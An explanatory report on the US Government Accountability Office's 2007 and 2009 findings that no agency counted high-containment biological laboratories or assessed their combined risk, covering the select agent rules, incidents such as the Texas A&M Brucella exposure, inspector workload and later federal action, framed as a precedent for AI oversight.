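# The US Government Accountability Office's reports on high-containment laboratories (2007–2009) as a precedent for AI oversight

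## The laboratory building boom after 2001 and the incidents that followed

High-containment laboratories are designed for work with dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. The United States built many new ones after the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several news organizations. In 2007 and again in 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that no federal agency was responsible for counting these laboratories or assessing their combined risk. This is an example of oversight lag, in which an activity grows faster than the government's ability to track and supervise it. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, which makes the laboratories a possible precedent.

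GAO audits the executive branch for Congress, examining how agencies spend public money and how well federal programs work. It studied the laboratories to answer questions from members of the House and Senate. GAO can recommend changes, but it cannot order an agency to make them, nor can it fine or close a laboratory.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual published since 1984 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal funder of medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The table condenses the version in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

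| Level | Pathogens | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard laboratory practice, a bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes, nose or mouth | Limited access, protective clothing, safety cabinets for work that may splash |
| BSL-3 | May infect through the air, sometimes fatally (example: West Nile virus) | Air that flows inward, self-closing double doors, decontamination of all waste |
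| BSL-4 | Exotic, with a high risk of life-threatening disease (example: Ebola virus) | A separate building or isolated zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out |

"High-containment" means BSL-3 or BSL-4. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. For example, the manual recommends BSL-2 for diagnostic tests on anthrax bacteria and BSL-3 for riskier experiments on the same bacteria.

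CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of the manual, states in its foreword that it "remains an advisory document". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, published in May 2009, explains that most laboratories follow the manual voluntarily, but that federal grants and contracts require compliance. A laboratory with no such grant or contract, and none of the pathogens that federal law singles out, could treat the manual as optional.

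### The letters, the money and the new laboratories

The anthrax letters carried New Jersey postmarks of September 18 and October 9, 2001. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) lists eleven cases of the inhaled form, including all five deaths, and eleven of the skin form. Spores also contaminated the postal facilities that sorted the letters and, through the mail, federal buildings around Washington.

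Congress responded by increasing funding for biodefense. NIH's funding for biodefense research was $53 million in fiscal year 2001 and had reached $1.5 billion two years later, according to GAO. The Congressional Research Service cited an outside estimate that total civilian biodefense funding rose from $690 million in fiscal year 2001 to $5.4 billion in fiscal year 2008.

Much of the new research needed high-containment space, and officials thought the country had too little. In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO's chief technologist Rhodes (2007) traced this view to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that led the biodefense work. NIAID considered the shortage of laboratories for developing vaccines and treatments the most conspicuous gap the attacks had exposed. Officials also worried about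 testing capacity, since states needed somewhere to examine suspicious samples in an emergency.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, recalled a consensus in the 1990s, before the letters, that there was too little high-containment space. In an interview for Bioterrorism Watch's *Biodefense 'gold rush' raising concerns as labs rapidly increase* (2008), she explained that researchers need this space because most of the diseases in question are rare in nature. They cannot learn about these diseases by following outbreaks, so they have to rely on animal experiments, which need containment. By 2008, though, she thought it debatable whether the country had too much space or still too little, and she wanted the government to explain itself.

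NIAID paid to build 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities, including Duke, Tufts, Colorado State and the University of Hawaii. It also funded two larger BSL-4 centers, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Agriculture had their own building projects, and each agency, including NIAID, judged its own needs. States used public health preparedness money to add BSL-3 rooms.

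Some of the motives for building had little to do with national need. Universities saw high-containment laboratories as a way to compete for federal grants and recruit faculty, according to the Congressional Research Service. Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, told Bioterrorism Watch that it was "kind of like a gold rush" and that institutions treated such a laboratory as a sign of being at the cutting edge. Pearson was a critic of the expansion, but his account of the incentives fits the Congressional Research Service's.

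### What the law covered

Federal regulation was based on lists of pathogens. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to list the pathogens and toxins that posed a severe threat to public health and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. These are called select agents, and CDC set up the Select Agent Program to regulate them. A laboratory that already held a select agent did not have to register unless it sent or received one.

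Congress closed that gap after the letters. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the program from transfer to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) matching powers over threats to animals and plants. Any institution holding a select agent now had to register with CDC or USDA, write security and biosafety plans, submit to inspection, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checked the background of everyone with access. Institutions that broke the rules faced civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The burden led some institutions, about 200 by the Congressional Research Service's figure, to destroy their stocks or give them away instead of registering.

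NIH had separate guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining segments from different sources. An institution that took NIH money for such research had to follow the guidelines and set up a committee to review the experiments. The guidelines did not bind institutions without NIH funding, though many companies chose to follow them.

A laboratory could therefore work at BSL-3 without being bound by any of these rules. West Nile virus, for example, calls for BSL-3 precautions but was not a select agent, so a company studying it did not have to register. If the company funded the research itself and did no recombinant DNA work for NIH, the NIH guidelines did not apply either, and the BMBL was only advice. The same was true for hantavirus and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. GAO wrote that laboratories without select agents were "not currently subject to oversight",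 which is slightly too strong, since it noted elsewhere in the same document that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the general workplace regulator, covered the safety of private-sector laboratory workers. But that agency had no authority over state and local government employees, and nobody regulated biosafety in all high-containment laboratories.

GAO pointed out that even BSL-4 laboratories had to register only if they held select agents. CDC officials believed they knew of every BSL-4 laboratory anyway, because nobody would pay for one without intending to use those agents. But a laboratory then under construction for the state of Virginia could open using harmless substitutes and never have to register.

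### The four incidents

Rhodes described three incidents to Congress in 2007, and GAO added a fourth in its 2009 report. GAO chose them because they represented different kinds of risk and because plenty of information about them was available, and it declined to generalize from them to other laboratories. It judged the overall safety record good, but the experts it consulted thought that many minor accidents went unreported. In October 2007, Insurance Journal carried an Associated Press count of more than 100 accidents and missing shipments, with no deaths, since 2003 at American laboratories handling the most dangerous germs and toxins.

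On February 9, 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a select agent that infects livestock and gives people a flu-like illness, which in severe cases reaches the nervous system. She was there because she knew how to operate the aerosol chamber. She had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, but she was neither trained nor authorized to work with *Brucella*. She was exposed while cleaning the chamber. According to Rhodes, investigators concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes because her safety glasses, adequate for tuberculosis, did not fit tightly.

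CDC inspectors arrived for a routine visit on February 22, thirteen days later. They noted 47 departures from the rules but could not have detected the infection, because nobody, including the worker, knew of it. She fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16.

The university was now legally required to tell CDC about the case but did not. In November 2006, GAO's staff visited the campus and met with all the key officials who knew about it. The staff asked whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent, and nobody disclosed the case. It became public in 2007 because the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, happened to find it in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law.

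CDC halted the *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all select agent work at the university that June, the first time it had suspended an entire institution. Its investigators found that vials and animals were missing and that some workers' blood tests suggested exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university argued that those exposures had happened elsewhere. It also proposed to count an exposure only once a worker had symptoms, but CDC rejected that interpretation. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, a record for the select agent program.

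Rhodes used the case to show the weakness of a system that relied on self-policing, and he faulted CDC's inspectors for failing to notice an exposed and sick worker. His criticism of the inspectors is unfair, because she had no symptoms when they visited in February. His concluding remarks put the inspection in April 2006, but the body of the same testimony gives the February date. His point about self-policing is much stronger. The university had not told CDC that it was doing aerosol work with *Brucella*, so the inspectors had no reason to check anyone's training for it, and after the diagnosis CDC depended on a report that never came.

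On June 8, 2007, lightning struck around a BSL-4 building that CDC was preparing to open in Atlanta. The building lost main and backup power for about an hour, which stopped the fans that keep air flowing inward. Construction workers on a neighboring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and CDC's managers had not noticed. There were no live agents inside, so the outage put nobody at risk of infection. It showed that an experienced owner could lose two layers of protection at once through a fault that no standard procedure required it to look for. Some of CDC's engineers had questioned the backup design years before, preferring simpler generators close to the building. In July 2008 a bird flew into a transformer and the backup generators failed again, this time cutting power to buildings that housed BSL-3 laboratories. CDC was also the regulator, but the Select Agent Program had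 no action to take on the 2007 outage because the new building had not yet registered.

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, broke out on farms near a site in Pirbright, England, where several laboratories worked with the live virus. Investigators found cracked drains, displaced joints and tree roots in the pipes. They suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the mud away, but they never established the cause. A disagreement over who should maintain a key pipe may have contributed. GAO saw a warning for the United States, where NIAID had helped pay for new university laboratories but left the universities to find part of the maintenance costs. The outbreak complicates the case for central oversight, though, because both organizations on the site held government licenses when the virus escaped.

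On August 6, 2008, the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, was the sole culprit in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. He had died on July 29, so no court tested the allegation. The Justice Department closed the case in early 2010 and stood by the conclusion.

The FBI had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to review its science. The review committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in a flask at the Army institute, which was consistent with the FBI's account, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The committee took no position on anyone's guilt and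 saw no classified material. Its chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

If the FBI was right, the attack that set off the building program came from inside a government high-containment laboratory. The attack is weak evidence about the program's own safety, because it happened before the expansion, when the select agent rules covered only transfers between laboratories. Assuming Ivins was guilty, GAO reasoned that he would be just one rogue insider in some 60 years, among several thousand scientists and technicians with the same opportunity. But GAO was concerned that each new laboratory adds to the number of people with the necessary skills and access. Better inventory records could not remove the risk, because microbes multiply and no laboratory can know exactly how many it holds.

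## What GAO found in 2007 and 2009

Congress could not learn from the four incidents how many high-containment laboratories the country had, or whether any agency was keeping count. GAO examined both questions in work that ran from September 2005 to June 2009. Rhodes gave preliminary findings to a House subcommittee on October 4, 2007, and GAO published its full report on September 21, 2009. Rhodes had expected to issue final recommendations in May 2008, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007), an account of the hearing from a University of Minnesota research center.

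### The two surveys

For the 2007 testimony, GAO questioned 12 federal departments and agencies that owned, used, funded or regulated high-containment laboratories. These agencies included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which contains CDC and NIH. GAO asked each one whether it had a mission to track all the BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, and whether it knew how many there were. All 12 answered no to both questions.

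The 2007 answers are strong evidence that nobody was in charge of the count, because each agency was describing its own duties and the 12 agencies included the obvious candidates. The 2009 report reprinted those answers, but HHS confirmed in its July 2009 comments on a draft that no law or presidential order required any agency to collect the number. Some agencies wanted it. The FBI needed it for forensic work, and intelligence officials told GAO that after another attack like the anthrax letters they would have to identify every place that could have prepared the material. Some intelligence agencies were responsible for tracking high-containment laboratories abroad, but they did not know the foreign total either.

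GAO also concluded that nobody was responsible for assessing the combined risk from all the laboratories. This was partly an inference, since the survey had asked about counting laboratories, but the select agent rules supported it because they required each institution to assess only its own laboratories. GAO had no evidence about whether the combined risk was large or small.

GAO's other survey, a web questionnaire run in April and May 2007, went to 724 people in the laboratories, such as biosafety officers, whom it had found through public sources. It received 295 replies, a response rate of 41%. Some respondents reported that their institutions had high-containment laboratories but no select agents, and so had not registered with the government.

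The replies prove that such laboratories existed but cannot be used to estimate how many. GAO had no complete list to sample from and did not choose its contacts at random, and two people could answer for the same institution. GAO acknowledged these limits in its appendix on methods, where it claimed only that unregistered laboratories existed. In the main text, it went a little further and suggested there "may be many".

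### Counting the laboratories

The only firm numbers for BSL-3 laboratories came from the Select Agent Program's register. The number registered with CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The number of registered entities (institutions such as universities or companies) with BSL-3 laboratories rose much less, from 150 to 242, since one entity may have many laboratories. The table combines GAO's annual figures for CDC's part of the program. Its last two rows show the number of laboratories and entities per inspector.

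| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 782 | 1,086 | 1,176 | 1,362 |
| Entities with those laboratories | 150 | 210 | 237 | 238 | 242 |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,335 | 9,603 | 10,134 | 10,473 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 29 | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| Program budget ($ million) | 14.2 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| Laboratories per inspector | 16.6 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 43.6 | 48.6 |
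| Entities per inspector | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

GAO said the number of laboratories had more than tripled, which is correct for registered laboratories but probably overstates how many were built. Full registration became compulsory only on November 12, 2003, so there is no comparable figure for 2001. The largest increase came between 2004 and 2005, when some institutions may still have been registering existing laboratories. From 2005 to 2008, the number of laboratories rose by 74% and the number of entities by only 15%.

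Institutions also decided for themselves whether to count a single room or a whole suite as a laboratory. The average entity had 2.8 laboratories in 2004 and 5.6 in 2008. Some of the added laboratories were new buildings, but an institution could also raise its count by upgrading an old room, bringing a select agent into an existing BSL-3 room, or listing the rooms of a suite separately. The number of people with approved access rose by only 24%. Even though that figure includes support staff and people working at BSL-2, it is hard to reconcile with three times as many busy laboratories.

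USDA's part of the register hardly changed, from 290 BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 to 281 in 2008. The two agencies' combined total grew from 705 to 1,643, a factor of 2.3. In 2008, a rule change moved eight entities from USDA to CDC. CDC's total rose by only four that year, so it would apparently have fallen without the transfer.

Other evidence also indicates that the expansion was real. State public health departments had 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 in 2003, according to a survey by their professional association. Only 12 of the 38 states that answered an earlier survey had such a laboratory in 1998, but all 50 states had one by March 2009. The country clearly gained a lot of high-containment space, but nobody can tell from the register how much.

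The BSL-4 figures need similar care. Rhodes testified that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, but the 15 included laboratories under construction and at least one still in planning. In 2009 GAO counted seven in operation, two more than before the attacks, and expected 13 once those under way were finished. The two documents also differed on which five existed before the attacks. The 2007 list included a laboratory on NIH's Maryland campus that was operating at an enhanced BSL-3, and the 2009 list replaced it with one in Galveston. These figures also mostly count facilities, which can contain more than one laboratory. CDC's two BSL-4 facilities contained six. GAO thought floor area would be a better measure, but the data often did not exist.

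Early news coverage left out some of these qualifications. CIDRAP News reported that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from 5 to 15, without mentioning that some were unbuilt. It also reported that GAO estimated there were nearly 1,400 BSL-3 laboratories in the country. GAO's 2007 figure of 1,356 covered only the laboratories registered with CDC or USDA, and GAO had made no estimate for the whole country.

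### Inspectors and their workload

CDC's side of the program is an example of oversight lag. Between 2004 and 2008, its inspectors increased from 25 to 28, while its annual budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. Laboratories per inspector nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49. Entities per inspector rose 44%, from 6.0 to 8.6, and approved people per inspector rose only 11%, from 333 to 370.

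All three ratios moved in the same direction, so there was a lag, but its size depends heavily on the unit counted. One reason to count entities is that inspectors visited institutions, which had to renew their registration every three years. But a visit to a university with six laboratories presumably took longer than one to a university with three, so the entity ratio likely understates the growth in work. The ratio also leaves out institutions that held select agents without a BSL-3 laboratory. The Congressional Research Service listed 323 entities of all kinds under CDC in February 2009, compared with GAO's 242.

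The size of the fall in the budget depends on the end year, and GAO's comparison ends in the lowest year of the series. The budget was $14.3 million in 2007, slightly more than in 2004, and CDC expected $13.6 million for 2009. However, these figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the money also had to pay for a separate import permit program. The budget for USDA's much smaller program grew from $2.5 million in 2005 to $5.2 million in 2009.

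GAO found no evaluation of how the larger workload had affected the quality of CDC's oversight. The Congressional Research Service cited investigations by HHS's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, which found that 11 of 15 universities and all eight state, local and private laboratories examined did not fully comply with the select agent regulations. But these investigations did not track compliance over time, so they cannot show whether it got worse as the inspectors' workload rose. Richard Besser, the CDC official responsible for the program, told the 2007 hearing that inspectors needed to interview more people and read a wider range of documents. Both more inspectors and a better inspection routine would help with that.

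### Aggregate risk

GAO's experts held that every high-containment laboratory carries some baseline risk, because people make mistakes, and that the total therefore rises as laboratories multiply. GAO put no numbers on this, but a simple calculation shows the logic. Suppose each laboratory has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident in a given year. It gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *N* laboratories and their accidents are independent, they all get through safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one serious accident somewhere in the country is therefore:

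1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p*, each laboratory's chance of an accident in a year, is 1 in 10,000, a number invented for illustration. The chance of at least one accident a year is about 4% with 415 laboratories and about 13% with 1,362, even though no individual laboratory has become more dangerous. An institution that assessed only its own risk, as the select agent rules required, would see no change.

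The calculation assumes that all laboratories are equally risky. Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that new laboratories would be riskier because they had less experience. If the 947 additional laboratories were each twice as risky as the original 415, the 13% would become 21%. By 2009 GAO had dropped Rhodes's claim, and it wrote that the relative risk of new and established laboratories was unknown. It added that no agency was responsible for determining whether total risk rose in proportion to the number of laboratories.

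The assumption that accidents are independent is also doubtful. Laboratories on one campus can share a power supply, as CDC's did, and laboratories across the country may share a training method or a faulty piece of equipment. Shared causes make accidents cluster, so for the same average number of accidents, fewer years would have any, but some would have several.

This estimate also depends on what counts as a laboratory. If the register grew mainly because institutions listed more rooms, it would make more sense to attach the risk to the institution. Scaled by the number of institutions, the chance of an accident rises from the same 4% to about 6.5%, half the figure that the laboratory count gives.

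GAO's definition of aggregate risks was little help, because it described the sum of the risk elements in operating "a high-containment laboratory", while the surrounding text was about the expansion as a whole. The probability of accidents also does not settle whether the laboratories were worth having. At the 2007 hearing, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas argued that better vaccines might justify some extra risk. HHS made a similar point about the draft of the 2009 report, crediting the new state laboratories with a faster response to influenza and SARS. An assessment of aggregate risk would have needed to consider how bad each kind of accident could be and what the country gained from the laboratories.

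### What registration missed

A laboratory with the rooms, equipment and staff to work with select agents did not have to register until it possessed one. CDC officials told GAO that many owners built laboratories to BSL-3 standards in anticipation of future work, then operated them at BSL-2 for some time. Such a laboratory could be ready to handle dangerous pathogens for years without appearing on the register.

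The gap was tolerable when laboratory owners were honest, since they would register before acquiring a select agent, but it mattered more if someone was dishonest. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily take a small quantity of a select agent to an unregistered laboratory and grow it there. Investigators would then have no list of places to search.

The list of agents could also be out of date. The coronavirus that causes SARS spreads from person to person and calls for BSL-3 precautions, but CDC only proposed making it a select agent in July 2009, six years after the 2003 outbreak. GAO also noted that the government might want to use unregistered laboratories if it needed extra capacity, but could not plan to do so without knowing where they were.

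Registering every BSL-3 laboratory would close much of the gap, but HHS warned that it could burden private laboratories and would require new federal resources. GAO agreed on both points.

Britain had a working alternative. Owners of new high-containment laboratories there had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, before starting work on human, animal or genetically modified pathogens. They needed the regulator's consent to work with genetically modified human pathogens and a license to work with animal pathogens. The law did not require them to consult the regulator before construction, but in practice its staff were involved from the design stage, when changes are cheapest. The government planned to make that consultation compulsory in April 2010.

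The Pirbright leak happened under this system, but licensing proved useful afterward. The authorities amended or withdrew the licenses of both organizations on the site. One of them, a company, regained its full license only after changing its procedures and passing joint inspections. The government also gave inspectors the power to order improvements or stop work, and accepted a recommendation to move regulation of animal pathogens from the agriculture department to the Health and Safety Executive. The comparison supports GAO's view that a government can keep track of all its high-containment laboratories, but gives less reason to expect that tracking them will prevent accidents.

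### The recommendations

The 2007 testimony contained no formal recommendations, but Rhodes warned that "unwarranted expansion without adequate oversight is proliferation, not expansion". Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, the group that had exposed the Texas A&M case, told the same hearing that the country could do the necessary work with a fifth of its existing capacity. GAO never endorsed a figure. The day after the 2009 report came out, GAO testified to the subcommittee that capacity might be below, at or above the national need, and that no agency could determine which.

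Its main recommendation was therefore that the National Security Advisor consult the departments involved and "identify a single entity charged with periodic governmentwide strategic evaluation" of the laboratories. The entity would determine how many laboratories the country needed, where and for what purpose, and compare that with the laboratories already in place. It would also assess the aggregate risks of the expansion and decide what kind of oversight was needed. Finally, it would work with scientists on national standards for designing, building and operating the laboratories, including their long-term maintenance.

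The proposed entity would evaluate and set standards, but GAO did not ask for it to license or inspect laboratories. The White House could have given the job to an existing agency, although *Centralize biolab oversight*, a news item by Katsnelson in the magazine *The Scientist*, reported that GAO wanted a new government body.

GAO addressed its other recommendations to HHS and USDA. It asked them to define exposure to a select agent clearly, the point Texas A&M had disputed, and to set up a way to share lessons from accidents. It also asked them to review how laboratories tracked their stocks and to invest in better tracking technology. If they considered a program to screen workers for reliability, GAO recommended that they first evaluate its cost and impact.

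HHS and USDA agreed with the recommendations addressed to them, and USDA also supported the single entity. HHS was more doubtful about central planning because laboratories last 50 years or more while needs change every year, and because agencies have different agendas and budgets. GAO responded by making the evaluation periodic. HHS also thought that sharing lessons might work better than national standards, but GAO rejected this because advice does not guarantee a minimum standard. The National Security Council, the White House body that the Advisor's staff serves, sent no comments.

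Some scientists thought there was already too much oversight. Peter Palese, a virologist at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, told Katsnelson that existing restrictions were driving good researchers away, and that stricter rules would neither prevent accidents nor stop a scientist who intended harm. GAO could not refute him, because it had not measured whether oversight reduced accidents.

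The safety record partly supported him. CDC (2007) reported that in four years, with about 400 registered organizations, it had confirmed three releases of select agents, all contained, and no thefts or losses. These figures depended on laboratories reporting their own accidents, which Texas A&M had failed to do. Hammond told the 2007 hearing that reports from other laboratories had jumped after that case became public. GAO also judged the safety record good, and wanted oversight to grow along with the laboratories to keep it good.

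## What the government did, from 2009 to 2026

The White House never took up GAO's main recommendation, a single entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. The National Security Advisor's staff, who had not commented on the draft report, responded in 2012 and disagreed. GAO's website lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented" without giving reasons for the disagreement. HHS had doubted in 2009 that central planning would work, and the White House may have thought the same, but that is a guess.

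GAO tracked the narrower recommendations separately for HHS and USDA.

| Recommendation | HHS | USDA | What GAO recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define exposure clearly and share lessons from accidents | Implemented | Implemented | Example scenarios of reportable events and an anonymous hotline, both in 2010 |
| Evaluate the cost and impact of any program to screen workers for reliability | Not implemented | Not implemented | Both agencies analyzed the effect on institutions but not on individual workers |
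| Review inventory controls and invest in better technology | Implemented | Not implemented | USDA issued guidance on long-term storage but reported no investment; the HHS entry repeats the scenarios and the hotline |

GAO was generous to count the hotline as a way of sharing lessons. It lets people report safety and security problems anonymously to an inspector general, but other laboratories learn nothing unless someone analyzes the reports and shares the results. The hotline is better suited to preventing the failure to report at Texas A&M, because a worker there could have used it to bypass the university's managers. In 2017 GAO found that the Select Agent Program still shared only limited information about incidents, partly because there was no agreement on how much it could release without endangering security.

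GAO credited HHS for inventory controls, but this looks like a clerical error because GAO's explanation never mentions inventories. In the same entry, GAO hoped that the agencies would eventually provide criteria for exposure, so those criteria were apparently unfinished too.

### Security rules, 2009–2012

The government was already reviewing its laboratories when GAO reported. In January 2009, President George W. Bush signed an executive order on laboratory biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse) and set up a working group of federal agencies. A separate federal task force studied biosafety (the prevention of accidents) that same year. In May 2009, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that it could wait for the reviews under way, or order a survey of existing laboratories and perhaps halt construction until it was complete. Members introduced bills on laboratory oversight,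 but Congress has never passed a general biosafety law.

In an executive order of July 2010, President Barack Obama told HHS and USDA to rank select agents by risk, consider shortening the list, and set physical security standards for the agents most open to misuse. A panel of federal security experts advised the two departments and recommended ways to improve the reliability of laboratory workers. The resulting rules, published in October 2012, created a top category called tier 1 for agents that could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy if deliberately released. By March 2017, tier 1 contained 13 of the 66 select agents and toxins, and about half of all registered institutions had approval to work with at least one of the 13.

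These measures addressed the danger of a rogue insider, which the FBI's case against Ivins had highlighted. They had much less to do with accidents like the infection at Texas A&M or the power failures in Atlanta. Neither the 2010 order nor the 2012 rules covered laboratories without select agents or the question of how many laboratories the country needed.

### The accidents of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent colleagues anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed, potentially exposing dozens of people. On July 11 CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. NIH also found smallpox on its own campus that month, in decades-old vials in the storeroom of a laboratory run by the Food and Drug Administration.

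The White House responded with a safety stand-down (a pause for checks) at all federal laboratories that handled infectious agents or toxins. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) describes this as one of several short- and long-term actions. On July 16 GAO repeated its 2009 finding that no federal entity was responsible for strategic planning.

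A larger failure came to light in May 2015, when the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax bacteria since 2004. GAO counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world, about one a week. Army investigators found too little evidence to blame any single point of failure. Agency documents recorded no infections from these shipments or from the smallpox vials.

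These accidents only weakly support GAO's main recommendation. CDC and the Army were federal bodies doing work that the select agent rules already covered, so a national count would have added no new information about them. It would also have missed the smallpox vials, which were forgotten in a storage room. The accidents give some support to the other half of the recommendation, national standards for how laboratories operate. In a 2016 report on pathogens that laboratories had failed to kill completely, GAO asked CDC and NIH for clear definitions of inactivation, consistent across the Select Agent Program, the NIH guidelines and the BMBL. A body responsible for national standards might have noticed earlier that the existing definitions did not match.

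In October 2015 the White House issued a memorandum on biosafety and biosecurity containing recommendations that, according to GAO, would have met its 2009 recommendation on determining how many laboratories the country needed. But in 2017 GAO added the condition "if implemented", and it never changed the status of the 2009 recommendation. Congress also ordered the Defense Department to study a narrower question, what laboratory infrastructure its own select agent work required. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, published in 2018, reported that the department had not finished the study.

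### How well the government watched the registered laboratories

After 2009, GAO paid more attention to the quality of existing oversight. In 2013 it reported that several federal agencies were duplicating inspections of the same registered institutions. The departments later made some progress in fixing this. In March 2016 GAO examined how federal departments supervised their own high-containment laboratories. It found that HHS and the Defense Department had plans to carry out safety recommendations, but some of the plans lacked time frames.

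In October 2017, GAO published its most thorough review of the Select Agent Program. GAO found that the program fell short on all five tests it had used for other industries where accidents are rare but potentially disastrous, such as nuclear power. The tests are whether an overseer is independent of those it oversees, able to review their compliance, technically expert, open with information and able to enforce its rules.

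The most basic problem was a lack of independence, because CDC and USDA owned some of the laboratories they regulated. Their safeguards included keeping most of their laboratories outside the program's chain of command and having CDC lead inspections of a USDA complex. But USDA's inspectors had examined their own agency's laboratories at least three times in 2015, according to The Express Tribune's coverage of the review.

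From 2003 through 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because federal institutions made up only 71 of the 386 on the register in 2009, so even-handed enforcement would produce about one or two out of ten. GAO had better evidence of favoritism in how the program handled failed inactivation. The program had referred various laboratories to HHS's inspector general over such incidents, but did not refer HHS's own laboratories after two incidents in 2014. Neither HHS nor USDA had ever fined a federal laboratory. HHS's inspector general reasoned that the government would gain nothing by paying itself, and that corrective plans worked better.

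The 2017 review also allows a rough check on whether the oversight lag of 2004–2008 continued. GAO counted 276 registered "laboratories" in December 2016, but it meant whole institutions, so the figure is not comparable with the 1,362 laboratories on CDC's register in 2008. It is more than a quarter below the 386 institutions registered in February 2009. CDC's budget for its part of the program rose from an expected $13.6 million in 2009 to about $21 million in fiscal year 2016. Its spending per institution roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation, from about $42,000 to $88,000, though the two budgets may not cover exactly the same duties.

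By this measure, the lag in the registered sector had narrowed or even reversed, which is inconsistent with the claim that American laboratory oversight has fallen steadily further behind since 2001. More money did not solve every problem, however. GAO still found gaps in staffing and training, and heavy workloads delayed inspectors' reports.

The number of registered institutions with BSL-3 laboratories also fell. CDC's side of the program alone had 242 in 2008, and the whole program had 187 in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Some institutions may have closed their laboratories. Others may have given up their select agents and continued BSL-3 work on other pathogens, which would take them off the register without reducing the country's high-containment work. Nobody can tell which happened more often, because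 the government still does not count the laboratories outside the program.

### From laboratories to experiments

In December 2022 Congress took a step toward GAO's recommendation by passing the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a response to COVID-19. Section 2312 required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a strategy for federal high-containment laboratories by December 29, 2023. OSTP had to assess how much capacity the government needed and compare it with existing capacity, including capacity at laboratories that others had built with federal money.

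In June 2023, members of the Senate HELP Committee (2023) and their House colleagues wrote to OSTP that they meant this as "an initial step" toward the single entity GAO had wanted. The capacity assessment did not cover laboratories built entirely with private money, and the members' summary did not mention aggregate risk. That October, Parker (2023), who had spent his career in biodefense, was still urging a House committee to back a national strategy for high-containment laboratories.

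By then the main argument in Washington was about a type of experiment called gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. This research became controversial in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on bird flu. In 2023 GAO and a federal advisory board on biosecurity both recommended extending oversight to some privately funded research.

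OSTP's policy of May 2024 covered only federally funded research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm, or that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The policy encouraged institutions without federal funding for life sciences to follow it, but did not require them to.

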